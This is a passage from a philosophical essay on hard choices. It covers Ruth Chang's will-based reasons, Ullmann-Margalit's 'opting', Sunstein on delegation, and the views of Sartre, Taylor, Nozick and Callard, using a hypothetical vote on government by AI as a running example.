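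Bootstrapping is much less worrying when two options are on a par in every respect that matters. Both options were already permissible, so nobody can use a commitment to excuse a wrong. Instead, the commitment makes one of the permissible options a mistake. The student could go to law school without fault before she committed to philosophy, but while the commitment lasts, she would be going against her reasons. If you keep asking her why philosophy is better for her, she will eventually have to say that she made it so. That is still bootstrapping, but it seems harmless when a person is choosing her own career, because neither choice would have been wrong by the standards she started with.

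Wang is more critical in *An internalist approach to hard choices*, arguing that by committing mistakenly a person can sometimes turn what she merely desires into what she ought to do. In the student's case, the worry is that if her heart was set on philosophy from the start, her commitment may be nothing more than that desire.

The limit of the will's authority also falls in an odd place. Suppose the law firm offers more worthwhile cases, and law's score for meaning rises from 4 to 5.6. Law now wins at almost every reasonable weight, and by 7.64 to 6 when money has a weight of 0.6. But philosophy still wins by 7 to 6.96 when money has a weight of 0.4. If that is enough for the careers to be on a par, the student can still make philosophy the better choice by committing to it, even though it trails by 1.64 at the other weight. If law's score for meaning rises to 5.7 instead, law wins at every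 reasonable weight, and no commitment, however wholehearted, can make philosophy the better choice.

Chang pictures the given facts as a fence, with the will free to create reasons in the space beyond it. A fence has to stand somewhere, and the change will be less abrupt if the range of reasonable weights has blurred edges. But neither point explains why the will should be so strong on one side and so weak on the other.

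*Do We Have Normative Powers?* (Chang 2020) expands the range of choices in which people can create will-based reasons. Chang now says they can do so whenever the reasons at stake are incommensurable, though the reasons they create may not decide the outcome. If all that matters is the number of lives saved, saving five people is exactly five times as good as saving one, so people can't create a will-based reason. If what matters is moral goodness, no such ratio exists, and a person can create a reason by committing, even though saving five may still be better. By this test, people can create reasons in nearly every choice.

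### What a commitment rests on

The student may ask why she should commit to meaning rather than security. If she answers that meaning matters more, she is citing a given reason, but those were supposed to have run out. If she has no answer, it is hard to see how committing differs from plumping, except that she takes it more seriously. Tenenbaum raised a similar objection about the academic who is wondering whether to retire.

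Chang accepts that reasons don't guide what a person wills. There can be given reasons to commit instead of tossing a coin, for example that it is good to take charge of one's own life. But Chang thinks it is misguided to ask why someone committed to this and not that, just as it is to ask why the teacher gave "glig" one meaning and not another, because both are things people simply do.

The comparison is not very comforting, because very little depends on what "glig" means. But Chang says that people can will something to be a reason only if it could count in favour of the action, so in ordinary circumstances you can't make wearing red shoes a reason to give Harry a kidney. The meaning that philosophy offers really does count in its favour, and the student lacks a reason only for siding with meaning against money.

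Committing also differs from plumping in what comes afterwards. Suppose the student takes up philosophy and the law firm repeats its offer a year later. If she had plumped for philosophy, her only reason to refuse might be the trouble of switching. If she had committed to it, she would have a further reason to refuse, and would be open to criticism for ignoring it.

This is a real difference, but it doesn't make the original step look more rational. The student still makes the most important move in her reasoning for no reason. Chang welcomes this. On the usual view, a rational person recognises the reasons she finds in the world and responds to them correctly. Chang complains that this leaves such a person following a script, and that an AI with a large enough database of reasons and appropriate responses might well count as rational in the same sense. Readers who think such an AI would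 be rational won't see this as a problem for the usual view.

Wang doubts that Chang's chooser is so active either. She can't control whether her given reasons run out, and she has to wait until they do before she can settle a choice by commitment. This objection seems a little unfair, since she still acts when the chance comes. But it does mean that a person whose given reasons were clear in nearly every choice would have few chances to settle anything by commitment.

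### Taking a commitment back

A person can stop willing anything she wills. Chang agrees, and says that we sometimes call this falling out of love, but she denies that it makes commitments easy to leave. After years together, Harry relies on you, and his reliance gives you reasons that outlast your commitment. Chang gives alimony as an example. A teenager can drop a commitment to a distant pop star with almost no consequences, which also seems right.

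All the drawbacks of leaving Harry come from given reasons, however. They don't show that the will-based reason was itself binding, and a reason that someone can dismiss whenever she likes may not seem to bind her. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity* Chang replies that given reasons can vanish just as suddenly. Someone with a passion for philosophy may wake up to a diagnosis of long-term depression and lose all at once her desire to do philosophy, the good it did her and her commitment to it. Nobody infers that the desire or the good never gave her a binding reason. Chang also doubts that reasons based on desires would stop binding people just because a phone app could instantly remove any desire they chose.

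This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a binding reason must be permanent, but a worse one for someone who wants commitments to hold against temptation. If a doctor tells the student to exercise, the medical reason remains however she feels on a wet morning. Her commitment to exercise, by contrast, lasts only while she keeps willing it, and people tend to stop on wet mornings. If she stays in bed while still committed, she goes against her will-based reason, but she can avoid this by withdrawing the commitment first.

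A promise is firmer than a commitment, because the person who receives it normally has to release you. The charter would be firmer still, because a voter could commit to it on polling day, withdraw her commitment the next morning, and still live under AI administration.

### Doing without willed reasons

Philosophers have long argued about whether our reasons come from our desires or from what is valuable. Chang suggests that the argument is stuck because both sides assume that all reasons are given. This is one of the three dogmas in her title, along with the assumptions that things can be better or worse without qualification and that there are only three ways for them to compare. She treats the deadlock as only a modest ground for doubting that all reasons are given, and rightly so, since many philosophical arguments have been stuck for centuries.

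Published comments on the lecture are sympathetic, up to a point. Pettit (2023), in *On Three Dogmas of Normativity*, finds Chang's case defensible at least against the dogmas about unqualified value and the three relations, though on a naturalistic account that differs from hers. Peter Railton, according to the PhilArchive summary of *Commitment and Reasons* (2023), accepts that some choices don't involve a strict comparison of the options. He then critically examines the dogmas about unqualified value and given reasons, and suggests other ways of thinking about them that could support a position very close to Chang's.

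Michael Bratman, an American philosopher known for his work on intentions and plans, offers a way to explain much of the student's behaviour without willed reasons. As Chang reports his view, an intention doesn't create a reason to carry it out, but consistency requires people to follow through on their intentions or give them up, and it is rational not to reconsider them constantly. Each step in a plan also adds ordinary given reasons to continue, as when the student decides on philosophy, then applies to a department, moves to another city and perhaps learns German.

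She might also adopt what Bratman calls a self-governing policy, a general intention to treat certain things as reasons when she deliberates. Chang objects that this involves pretence. If meaning isn't a reason, a clear-headed person can't treat it as one, and if it is a reason, the policy doesn't make it one.

This objection looks weak when the options are on a par. Meaning is already a reason for the student, and any weight on money from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable. If she adopts a policy of using only weights from 0.4 to 0.45, she is settling a question that her reasons left open, not pretending anything. Philosophy will then come out ahead in every later comparison, as it did when she committed.

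The difference between the two accounts matters if she later gives money a weight of 0.6 and goes to law school. On Bratman's account she has broken her own policy, and on Chang's she has also, if her commitment still stands, chosen the career she had less reason to choose. Chang can point out that people who abandon a vocation often feel they have betrayed something, and that mere inconsistency doesn't usually feel like that. But they have usually also let down colleagues and wasted years of training, and these given reasons may explain the feeling.

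Wang uses desire to explain how the weights are narrowed. On Wang's view, a choice is hard when a person has many desires and can permissibly add them up in several ways that give different rankings. The person resolves it by moderating the strength of her desires, much as Elson's student might with a therapist's help. Chang would object that nobody can want something just by deciding to. That is true, but people often want something more strongly after thinking about it for a week.

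Raz allows that people can create reasons by their say-so, as they do when they make promises. Philosophers call this ability a normative power. On Raz's account, people have such a power because it is desirable, all things considered, that they should be able to change their reasons this way. Chang doubts that we could ever know which powers we had, since we can't tell in advance how badly people will abuse them. Her main objection is that Raz's powers don't make our reasons distinctively up to us. If you promise to wash my car, you have a reason to wash it because promises are binding, just as a driver has a reason to swerve when a boulder falls in front of her. You were free to promise or not, but you have the same freedom over other acts, such as punching me on the nose.

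Victor Tadros, who wrote the other half of the same symposium, suggests that deontic values, such as rights and duties, can explain our normative powers. Chang objects to all such explanations. She says that the value of autonomy may explain why you have a reason to avoid slavery, but it doesn't let you decide whether you have that reason.

Many people would settle for less freedom than Chang wants. Perhaps anyone who wholeheartedly takes up a worthwhile career simply has a reason to stick at it. Chang argues that no such principle could cover commitments, because a person who commits is trying to create a reason. If a principle supplied the reason, she couldn't create it herself, yet she would get it only by trying to, which would be strange. But this argument relies on Chang's own description of committing. Someone who throws herself into philosophy may just be trying to become a philosopher,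 not to create reasons.

On that humbler account, the student gets her new reason only once she has taken up philosophy, so it can't help her to decide. She can still choose philosophy sensibly, stick at it and be right to do so, but she can't say that it was the better choice when she made it.

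## Opting: decisions that replace the values used to make them

The student choosing between law and philosophy can judge both careers by values she expects to keep, more or less, whichever she chooses. In *Opting* (1985), Ullmann-Margalit considered people who can't do this because their decision will replace many of the beliefs and values they are using to make it. Her *Big Decisions* (2006) keeps much of the earlier text and adds a second argument and a story about a reluctant father.

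### Small, medium and big decisions

Both papers start from an analogy with physics. Newton's laws work for middle-sized objects, but physicists need other laws for the very small and the very large. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that decision theory likewise works for middle-sized decisions and may fail at the extremes.

A decision is small when the chooser's reasons are perfectly balanced, as with the identical boxes of corn flakes, but it needn't be trivial. Ullmann-Margalit had already studied such cases with the American philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser in a 1977 paper, "Picking and Choosing", which defended picking as rational. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, finds three kinds of case in their paper. A shopper picks a can of pickles because the cans don't differ. A player in front of two identical doors, one of which hides a treasure, picks because she can't tell which is which.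 A traveller who could compare hotels picks one without doing so, to save time.

Near the end of the paper, the two also suggested that picking may be at the core of what makes us who we are. This is surprising, since an emigrant doesn't find two countries as alike as two cans. If she ends up picking, something other than similarity must keep her reasons from settling the decision.

Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, argues that rational choice theory rules out such a failure. If a rational person maximises some value, no choice is difficult in principle, though the calculation may be hard. She challenges this view with cases that include big decisions.

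### The marks of opting

Ullmann-Margalit has only personal decisions in mind, not those people make in an official role. A decision must have four features to count as opting.

To count as opting, a decision must be likely to transform the chooser's core beliefs and values. Every choice changes us a little, but opting causes a sharp break. A bereavement or a stock market crash can also cause one, but people don't choose these events.

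The decision must be irrevocable, meaning that going back is impossible or would take far too great a sacrifice. Ullmann-Margalit adds that going back may not make sense, because the person who made the decision has changed. That person might wish to be her old self, just as she might wish to be someone else, such as a Rothschild.

The chooser must also believe that she has a real choice between at least two viable options, and that her decision will change her permanently.

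Finally, the option she rejects must continue to matter to her. We can usually tell someone's life story without listing everything she turned down, but an opter's story would be incomplete without the life she didn't lead. She may measure the success of her actual life against it.

Ullmann-Margalit's examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and the socialist Zionists who left everything behind in the 1920s and went to Palestine to become the "New Jews" of their ideals. Any account of Edward's life would have to mention the throne he gave up, but it is less obvious that abdicating changed what he valued. The pioneers fit the definition better, because they went in order to become different people.

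She also separates choices between two new lives from choices between a new life and the present one. A gifted teenager who could become a concert pianist or a nuclear physicist faces the first kind. The charter vote is the second kind, though even a no vote might change things a little. A country that had narrowly rejected government by AI would probably keep thinking about it whenever its politicians handled something badly.

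### Converting and drifting

Converts also know that their lives are about to change, but they don't believe they have a choice, and afterwards they usually condemn the way they used to live. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live as a peasant, and that the Apostles were too when they left their families to follow Jesus. An observer might not be able to tell converting from opting, since the difference lies in how the person sees the situation.

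A formal change of religion may not be converting in this sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, who were Jews, became Christians because their religion hindered their careers. They may have been opting or making a fairly ordinary decision.

Drifters know that they are making decisions but don't notice that any of them is big. They can see only in retrospect how a series of small steps determined the course of their lives. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that people can end up locked into a career or a marriage without having definitely decided on it. In fiction, she thinks, Effi Briest drifts into her brief and disastrous affair, while Anna Karenina opts for hers.

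Chang uses "drifting" differently. Someone who follows her friends into parenthood, knowing that it will change her life, drifts in Chang's sense but not in Ullmann-Margalit's, because she can see that the decision is big.

Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find opting so hard to face that they disguise it. A person may deceive herself that a first irreversible step is an ordinary one. Or she may dwell on one option until it seems inevitable, so that she feels like a convert and no longer has to weigh the options. Politicians could encourage the first kind of disguise by handing departments over to AI one at a time and calling each transfer routine. They could encourage the second by announcing that government by AI is coming whatever anyone does.

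### Why nobody can opt optimally

Unlike a conversion, opting is a decision we expect reasons to settle. Following the philosopher Jon Elster, Ullmann-Margalit treats a choice as rational if it best satisfies the person's desires, given their beliefs. The beliefs must rest on enough evidence, and both the beliefs and the desires must be consistent. These beliefs and desires form the person's rationality base, and Ullmann-Margalit's argument is about what opting does to it.

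1. What it is rational for a person to do depends on her rationality base.
2. Opting replaces her rationality base with another.
3. So what it is rational for her to do after opting depends on a different base from the one she chose with.
4. When she chooses, she can't know what the new base will be.
5. She can therefore judge the options only by her present base.
6. Her present base has no special authority over a life that she will live, and assess, by another.
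7. So the usual notion of rational choice does not cover opting.

Ullmann-Margalit doesn't state step 6 outright, but the argument depends on it, and she implies it when she calls the present base a prison. Her opter is conscientious and fully informed, and takes account of everything she now believes about her future states of mind. Ullmann-Margalit thinks this isn't enough, even though nobody could do better.

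People often change their minds without causing trouble for decision theory, so the argument depends on what sort of change opting brings. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three levels. The top level consists of the canons of rationality, such as the rule that one should maximise expected utility. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, was concerned with this level when he asked whether scientists can rationally exchange one paradigm for another with its own canons. The bottom level consists of the particular probabilities and utilities that a person assigns. The middle level is how she comes to assign them, including what she notices and what she treats as evidence.

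Changes at the bottom level can be large and still be predictable. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 0.5 chance that AI budgeting will cut waste. She puts the chance of lower taxes at 0.8 if it does and 0.2 if it doesn't, so her overall probability of lower taxes is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5. Then an audit persuades her that the chance of less waste is 0.9. Her probability of lower taxes rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. Anyone who knew her old beliefs and how the audit changed her view of waste could have calculated the new figure, because the audit didn't change the 0.8 and the 0.2. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed the theory of such changes.

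Ullmann-Margalit says that opting also disturbs the connections. She compares it to a gestalt switch, in which the lines on the page stay the same but figure and background change places. A citizen might now see an unaccountable power at work when an AI system closes a village clinic, but after ten years under the charter she might see a sensible use of nurses. She cannot calculate from her present beliefs whether this will happen. But her canons of rationality need not change, since she may be maximising expected utility both before and after. That is why Ullmann-Margalit puts the change at the middle level.

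She doesn't show that actual big decisions have this effect. New parents, for instance, still recognise most of the same things as evidence and care about most of the same people. If having a child mainly changes many particular utilities, parents can predict much more than step 4 allows.

### Opting reasonably

"Rational" can mean optimal, reasonable, or just not mad. Ullmann-Margalit's argument challenges only the claim that a person can opt optimally. She points out that opters aren't irrational, because nobody can be irrational about something unless there is a rational way to do it. In 1985 she left open whether people can opt reasonably.

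She did suggest one reasonable strategy, cutting the big decision into small, reversible steps. A woman who isn't sure about marrying a man might live with him first. An academic with an offer from a country she has never visited might teach there for a term, then spend a year there with her family. By the time she makes the final decision, she will probably no longer see it as opting.

This is sensible advice. Small steps let a person learn what a new life is like, but they may also change the values by which she judges what she learns. Suppose that a citizen always wants AI to run slightly more of the government than she is used to, say ten percentage points more. When it runs nothing, she votes for ten per cent and would be appalled by a hundred. Once she is used to ten, she votes for twenty. After ten votes, AI runs everything. She would have rejected this result at the start, but she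 approved of every step and never wanted to reverse one, although she could have.

Taking small steps deliberately is still better than drifting, because someone who knows where the steps may lead can write down beforehand what would make her stop. But she may later find those reasons outdated.

### The man who didn't want to be boring

A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He now approved of having a boring parent's preferences, which he had wanted not to have before the birth. Ullmann-Margalit wonders how anyone could assess whether he opted rightly: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

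His happiness is weak evidence that he chose the better life, because either life would have made him a man who was glad of it. If he had stayed childless, he would probably have approved of that too, and gone on feeling sorry for his friends. The charter's supporters face the same difficulty when they appeal to how they will feel later.

The story also shows that the problem can arise without ignorance. Contrary to step 4, the man knew quite well what he would come to value. He still had to decide whether his present distaste or his future contentment should count, and he couldn't settle that from what he knew about the future.

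Chang thinks that ordinary theories of rational choice can deal with such cases. Ulysses's case is an easy one. He knew that the sirens' song would make him want to steer onto the rocks, so he was right to have himself tied to the mast. The preferences he was guarding against were irrational, whereas a contented parent's are not.

Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman is a closer match. As a young socialist, he wants to give the peasants the land he will inherit, but he expects to turn conservative with age. So he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and asks her never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. Parfit seems to suggest that the younger self is the real one, but Chang sees no reason to regard a childless person as more real than the parent he may become.

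Her main proposal is that a person should learn what she can about her future preferences, use it to inform her present ones, and then follow those present preferences. Someone who now dreads having children can talk to parents who used to feel the same way. Learning that she might well be ecstatic as a parent may lead her to prefer taking the risk, or may only weaken her preference against it. How much it matters to her depends on what she is like now, such as how cautious she is. Chang says this is already the standard view, and that hardly anyone keeps the same utilities for life.

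Ullmann-Margalit had already granted that an opter can decide this way, by consulting present desires informed by beliefs about her future self. The complaint is that the decision has no authority over the life to come. Chang answers that reason may require us to choose by our present preferences. That is a respectable principle, and most people follow it most of the time. It also means that if the man had consulted parents and still found their contentment repellent, he would have been right to stay childless, however happy fatherhood would have made him.

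Chang's alternative is a master utility function, the one your ideal self would have if it knew every relevant fact about your life. This function could rank your two sets of preferences, and if it favoured the ones you would have as a parent, you should follow them even though you don't yet share them. This would solve the problem if we knew where the master ranking comes from. If the ideal self starts from your present values, those values decide the matter again, and if it starts from what is good for you, we need a theory of what that is. Chang also believes that many such options are on a par, and in those cases the master function presumably wouldn't favour either.

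She also objects to judging an action's rationality by whatever values a person has at the time. On that view, it would be rational for someone to ruin all her other projects if her values briefly favoured doing so. The objection seems right, but it counts against step 1, which Ullmann-Margalit took from the standard theory of rational choice. If step 1 is wrong, the theory needs more repair than she supposed.

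### Choosing a framework

Ullmann-Margalit did not address the top level in 1985, but her second argument, added in 2006, does. As Ben-Menahem reports it, we always give reasons from within some framework, so we can't give reasons for the framework itself. For example, we can't justify deduction without using it, or cite moral reasons for choosing to be moral. Ullmann-Margalit concluded that we adopt our most basic canons of morality, logic and rationality in total freedom, without appeal to reasons.

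Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make big decisions without much reasoning, but denies that logic forces them to. The opposing argument treats our deepest values as axioms that we can't test because we derive everything else from them. People's values aren't arranged like that. Nobody could list all of her beliefs, let alone put them in deductive order, and people often discover that a conviction they thought fundamental was rather shallow.

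She thinks we revise values much as scientists revise theories, by looking at what follows from them. People who lost faith in communism or in kibbutz life usually saw where it had led before they questioned its foundations. A man who enjoys meat may learn what cattle farming does to the environment and become a vegetarian. If he belongs to a religion that demands animal sacrifice, he may then leave it. He doesn't need to make a leap, because each change gives him a reason for the next.

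This is a convincing reply to the argument about frameworks, but a weaker one to the 1985 argument, which doesn't treat values as axioms and relies only on the claim that opting changes how a person assigns them. The kibbutz example even supports Ullmann-Margalit slightly, because the members had to live there before they became disillusioned. Criticism from within works best when people can see the consequences of a decision and still change course, but an opter can't change course.

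Ben-Menahem also draws on the philosopher Hili Razinsky, who regards ambivalence as a normal part of rational belief. On this view, a big change often begins with doubts that a person has had for years, and needn't involve a break in the self. The man in the story may have slightly envied his boring friends all along. If so, fatherhood strengthened something he already valued, and he had some reason to become a father beforehand. The same might be true of charter supporters who love democracy but can't bear election campaigns. A wholehearted democrat who expects the charter to convert her could not claim such a prior reason.

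### Judging by welfare instead

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had written with Ullmann-Margalit, took up her idea of opting in *Deciding to Opt* (2023). He agrees that such decisions are a serious problem for decision theory, because the chooser's preferences do not stay constant. His examples include becoming a monk, changing nationality and getting divorced. He proposes that people ask which option would make their lives better, rather than which would satisfy their preferences. The answer depends partly on pleasure, a sense of purpose and what psychologists call psychological richness, meaning varied experiences, including ones that change a person's values.

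The proposal helps when the options differ greatly in welfare. If the man had been heading for misery as a father, his coming to approve of it would have been a poor defence. But people disagree about welfare, and opting can change their views of it. A future monk may care about pleasure now and only about purpose later. Counting psychological richness as a good may also slightly bias the comparison towards opting, since it gives people a reason to opt simply because opting will disrupt their values. Sunstein admits that the right conception of welfare may be hard to find, but insists that it is the right thing to look for.

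The difficulty extends to public policy. Officials who nudge people towards one option often defend the nudge by saying that it will leave people better off by their own judgement. Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, argue that for certain decisions this test is indeterminate. Suppose one government encourages people to have children, another discourages them, and nearly everyone in both countries ends up pleased. Both policies pass the test if we ask people afterwards, so we can't use it to decide which was better. A government that introduced the charter and defended it by pointing to contented citizens would be relying on the same test.

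### Leaving the decision to someone else

A person overwhelmed by decisions may want somebody else to make them. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit 1998), a working paper that *Ethics* published in revised form the next year, studies the strategies people use to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier. People adopt rules and routines, take small steps, flip coins and delegate. As a first approximation, they should minimise the combined burden of deciding and harm from mistakes.

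Suppose a town council has 1,000 building permit applications to decide and considers each mistake as bad as losing 20 hours of work.

| Strategy | Hours for the council | Hours for others | Mistakes | Total cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide each case itself | 2,000 | 0 | 10 | 2,200 |
| Write a rule for clerks to apply | 300 | 100 | 50 | 1,400 |
| Delegate to a planning officer | 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,420 |

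Delegating doesn't quite give the lowest total, but it leaves the council with by far the smallest burden, because the officer takes on the work. If an AI system did that work instantly and made the same number of mistakes, the total would fall to 420, which is much of the charter's appeal. But in *Second-Order Decisions*, a later version of the paper, Sunstein (2023) warns that no single scale fits all these costs, which include boredom, regret and shame. He adds that a failure of responsibility may also be a cost, but of a different kind.

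Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit accept that delegating is sometimes a mistake. It can be unfair, as when one parent leaves a child's drinking problem entirely to the other. It can also be an abdication of responsibility, especially if elected politicians hand judgements about values to experts whom voters can't remove. Delegating to an AI system might not be unfair, since the system might not mind the extra work, but the objection about abdication would still apply.

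The usual safeguard is control. A legislature can treat its delegate as an adviser, overrule it or abolish it, and a delegate that knows this may need no further supervision. Some people give up control completely, but then everything depends on whether they chose a good delegate. The charter's voters would be in that position permanently. The charter would spare them thousands of medium-sized decisions about drains and school buildings, but they would first have to make one big decision themselves, to adopt it.

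### When reasons give out

Chang's committer and Ullmann-Margalit's opter both face a choice that their reasons can't settle. The committer's reasons can't settle it because her options are on a par by her current standards. The opter's present values may clearly favour one option, but she is about to exchange those values for others and can't show that the present ones should decide.

The committer then puts her will behind one option and, if Chang is right, this gives her a new reason for it before she acts, whereas the opter gets no reason from choosing. The opter judges as well as she can by her present values, tries small steps if she can, and then goes ahead without a guarantee that the person who lives with the result will judge as she did. Chang reports that Ullmann-Margalit called this a leap of faith, and takes her to mean that the opter chooses arbitrarily, which in Chang's terms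 would be plumping.

A committer can withdraw her commitment, and may not even have noticed making it, whereas an opter knows that she is changing her life and can't change it back. If she is later glad of her choice, this may be because the choice gave her the values by which she approves of it.

Someone could both commit and opt, but only if her given reasons allow it. The supporter in the first section valued self-government at 6 and the charter at 1.6 by her present values. If those figures reflect her given reasons, the reasons haven't run out, and on Chang's theory no commitment can make the charter the better choice for her. She can still vote for it, but she would be opting against her own present judgement. A neighbour who finds the two ways of life on a par could commit to the charter first and so have a reason to vote for it. That reason would last only as long as she kept willing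 it, and life under the charter might change what she wills.

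## Other accounts of how people make themselves

For Chang, a person's will can settle a choice only when her given reasons don't. Jean-Paul Sartre, the French existentialist, thought that she had no given reasons. Charles Taylor and Agnes Callard hold instead that people discover the values they live by. These philosophers disagree about what a person starts with, how she changes herself, and where her new values come from.

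### Sartre's student

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) describes a pupil who came to him for advice during the war. The pupil wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His father was inclined to collaborate, and his mother had nobody else to live for. He could stay with her or leave for England and join the Free French. Staying would certainly help her, but if he left, he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or be given a desk job for the rest of the war.

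Sartre considers where the student might look for an answer. The Christian teaching is to love one's neighbour, but his mother and his countrymen are both neighbours. Kant tells him to treat people as ends and never merely as means, but he may be using the people who fight on his behalf if he stays, or his mother if he goes. He could ask a priest, but some priests were in the resistance and others collaborated, so he would more or less choose his advice by choosing his priest.

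The student proposed to go by his feelings, and to stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre answered that only staying would prove that he loved her that much, so the student couldn't use the feeling to decide whether to stay. This seems exaggerated, since a man who has already nursed his mother through two illnesses has some idea of how much he loves her. But he may not know whether he loves her enough for this, and Sartre's argument requires only that. Sartre's advice was "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

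On this account, the student starts in a situation he didn't choose, but no values bind him. He chooses a morality, either personal devotion or loyalty to a wider cause, and it has value for him because he chose it. Sartre denies that this makes the choice a whim. He compares it to painting, where nobody asks which picture a painter ought to paint, but we can judge the picture once it exists.

The choice need not be deliberate. Sartre says that a decision to marry or join a party usually expresses an earlier, more spontaneous decision about what to be. He also thinks that whoever chooses a way of life chooses it for everyone, so a man who marries commits all humanity to monogamy. Chang's view is surely more sensible on this point. Her will-based reasons apply only to the person who wills them, so the student could stay at home without thinking that every son should.

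### Taylor's reply

Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, thinks that Sartre's example counts against Sartre. The student is torn because his mother and his country both have a claim on him that he did not choose. If he had created those claims by choosing them, he could escape the dilemma by declaring one of them dead. Cohen's *Existentialist Voluntarism as a Source of Normativity* (2008) quotes Taylor's further point that, on Sartre's view, the student could equally give himself an agonising dilemma about going out for an ice cream, and then decide not to have the dilemma.

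This reply rests on a theory of what people are like. Taylor (1985), in *What is human agency?*, starts from Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their own desires, and distinguishes two ways of judging them. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, explains the distinction with someone eating ice cream on a beach. If she chose vanilla over strawberry, she just felt like vanilla, which Taylor calls weak evaluation. If she sees a child drowning and drops the ice cream to help, she is judging the desire to help worthier than the desire to eat, which is strong evaluation. She could prefer strawberry tomorrow without anything being wrong, but something would be badly wrong with her if she stopped caring whether children drown. Taylor concludes that strong evaluations are subject to standards that don't depend on what we want or choose.

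One of Cohen's two defences of Sartre is that Taylor assumes a self that already has values before it chooses, whereas for Sartre there is only an ability to choose. This doesn't explain why the student is in agony over abandoning his mother, since a self that was only an ability to choose would have no relationship with her.

Cohen's other defence is better. He grants that the student didn't choose either claim, but says that when they are equally compelling the student can still choose between them on no basis. People needn't live like this all the time, since they mostly act on the ends they have and only occasionally stand back from all of them. Cohen admits that such a choice is arbitrary, but argues that it belongs to the student because it came from his will and nothing outside him caused it. He also argues that the choice gives the chosen option some value for the student, since nobody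 is neutral about what he does on purpose. Someone who pulls on odd socks by accident can laugh about it, while someone who was trying to match them will be embarrassed. But the embarrassment shows only that he wanted to succeed, not that wanting to wear the brown pair made it better than the black.

An existentialist could also borrow from Simone de Beauvoir. According to *Rethinking Existentialism* (Webber 2023), Sartre held in the mid-1940s that a person's projects last only as long as she keeps endorsing them, while Beauvoir held that they gradually become ingrained and influence her more. That would explain why the student can't declare his mother's claim dead, since his devotion to her has had twenty years to become ingrained. But this account makes his own past the source of the claim, and a neglectful son might owe his mother something too.

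Taylor's reply therefore seems right about where the claims come from, but it doesn't tell the student which of them to follow. Middelkoop (2020), in *A Phenomenological Defence of Radical Re-evaluation*, quotes Taylor's description of someone who questions even her deepest evaluations. Unlike a utilitarian, she has no fixed yardstick, but she tries to put into words her "deepest unstructured sense of what is important". The student might start by saying that he wants to avenge his brother, and realise as he talks that he is mostly ashamed of his father. England may then attract him less, or he may see that he could deal with the shame at home.

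Taylor thinks a person starts with an inarticulate sense of what matters and changes herself by putting it into words, though the value was there before she did so. Middelkoop objects that Taylor doesn't adequately defend the idea that no yardstick is correct for everybody, or explain why the lack of one would oblige us to keep re-evaluating. Articulation also has a practical limit, since the student may find exactly the right words for both claims and still be torn.

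### Nozick on giving reasons their weight

The American philosopher Robert Nozick explored a position between these two in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He wanted an account of free will in which people originate something of value rather than just being places where things happen. Harvard's *Meeting 7* (2019), a handout for a course on the book, sets out his proposal. We don't choose what counts as a reason, so the student can't decide that his mother's despair counts for nothing. But reasons often have no precise weight before he decides. In deciding, he gives them weights that are rough but definite enough to favour an option, and these weights set a precedent. If he stays because devotion to one person matters more than a distant cause, he should weigh similar reasons similarly next time.

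This resembles the narrower range of weights that the student choosing between law and philosophy adopted when she committed to meaning. But on Nozick's account, unlike Chang's, no one can create a new reason.

The student could just as well have chosen other weights, so the decision may seem arbitrary. Nozick considered answering that a decision isn't arbitrary if it is self-subsuming, meaning that the weights it sets up support a general principle that requires both the act and the adoption of those weights. In an example with invented numbers, staying scores 9 for devotion and 2 for country, while leaving scores 1 and 7. The student can also score ways of weighing things, because these have consequences too. A habit of putting devotion first scores 8 for devotion and 3 for country, while a habit of putting country first scores 2 and 8.

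| Weight on devotion | Staying | Leaving | Habit of putting devotion first | Habit of putting country first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

If he gives devotion a weight of 0.7, he should stay, and he should also be someone who puts devotion first, so his weighting supports itself. Some weightings would not. If he gave nearly all the weight to his mother's advice, and she advised him to think for himself, his weighting would imply that he should give her advice less weight.

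A weight of 0.2 also passes. Under that weight, he should leave and be someone who puts his country first. The Harvard handout raises this problem of conflicting self-subsuming decisions, and Nozick gave up the proposal because he doubted that self-subsumption made a decision any less arbitrary. He was right, because a fanatic who gives all the weight to his leader's orders also passes if the leader has ordered everyone to do so.

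The handout also raises the question of what makes the student accept one set of reasons over the other. If nothing causes him to accept them, his choice is as mysterious as the one Sartre describes. If something does, we can ask whether he was free with respect to that cause. This leaves the more modest idea that a decision can set a precedent, which needs no special theory of free will.

### Aspiration

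The philosopher Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people make large changes of value by working their way into new values over months or years, not by deciding. On her account, looking for the moment of choice misses most of what they do. Love seems to fit this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that smiling at a new acquaintance isn't transformative, and neither is having coffee or, later, dinner with them. Yet someone looking back on a relationship of several decades may find that it has changed nearly everything about her.

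Callard is interested in people who try to come to love something, though people can also fall in love without trying. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to appreciate classical music. The student doesn't love it yet, or she would listen for pleasure and wouldn't need the class. She isn't after an easy credit either, or she would do the minimum. She suspects there is something wonderful in the music but can't hear much of it, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony.

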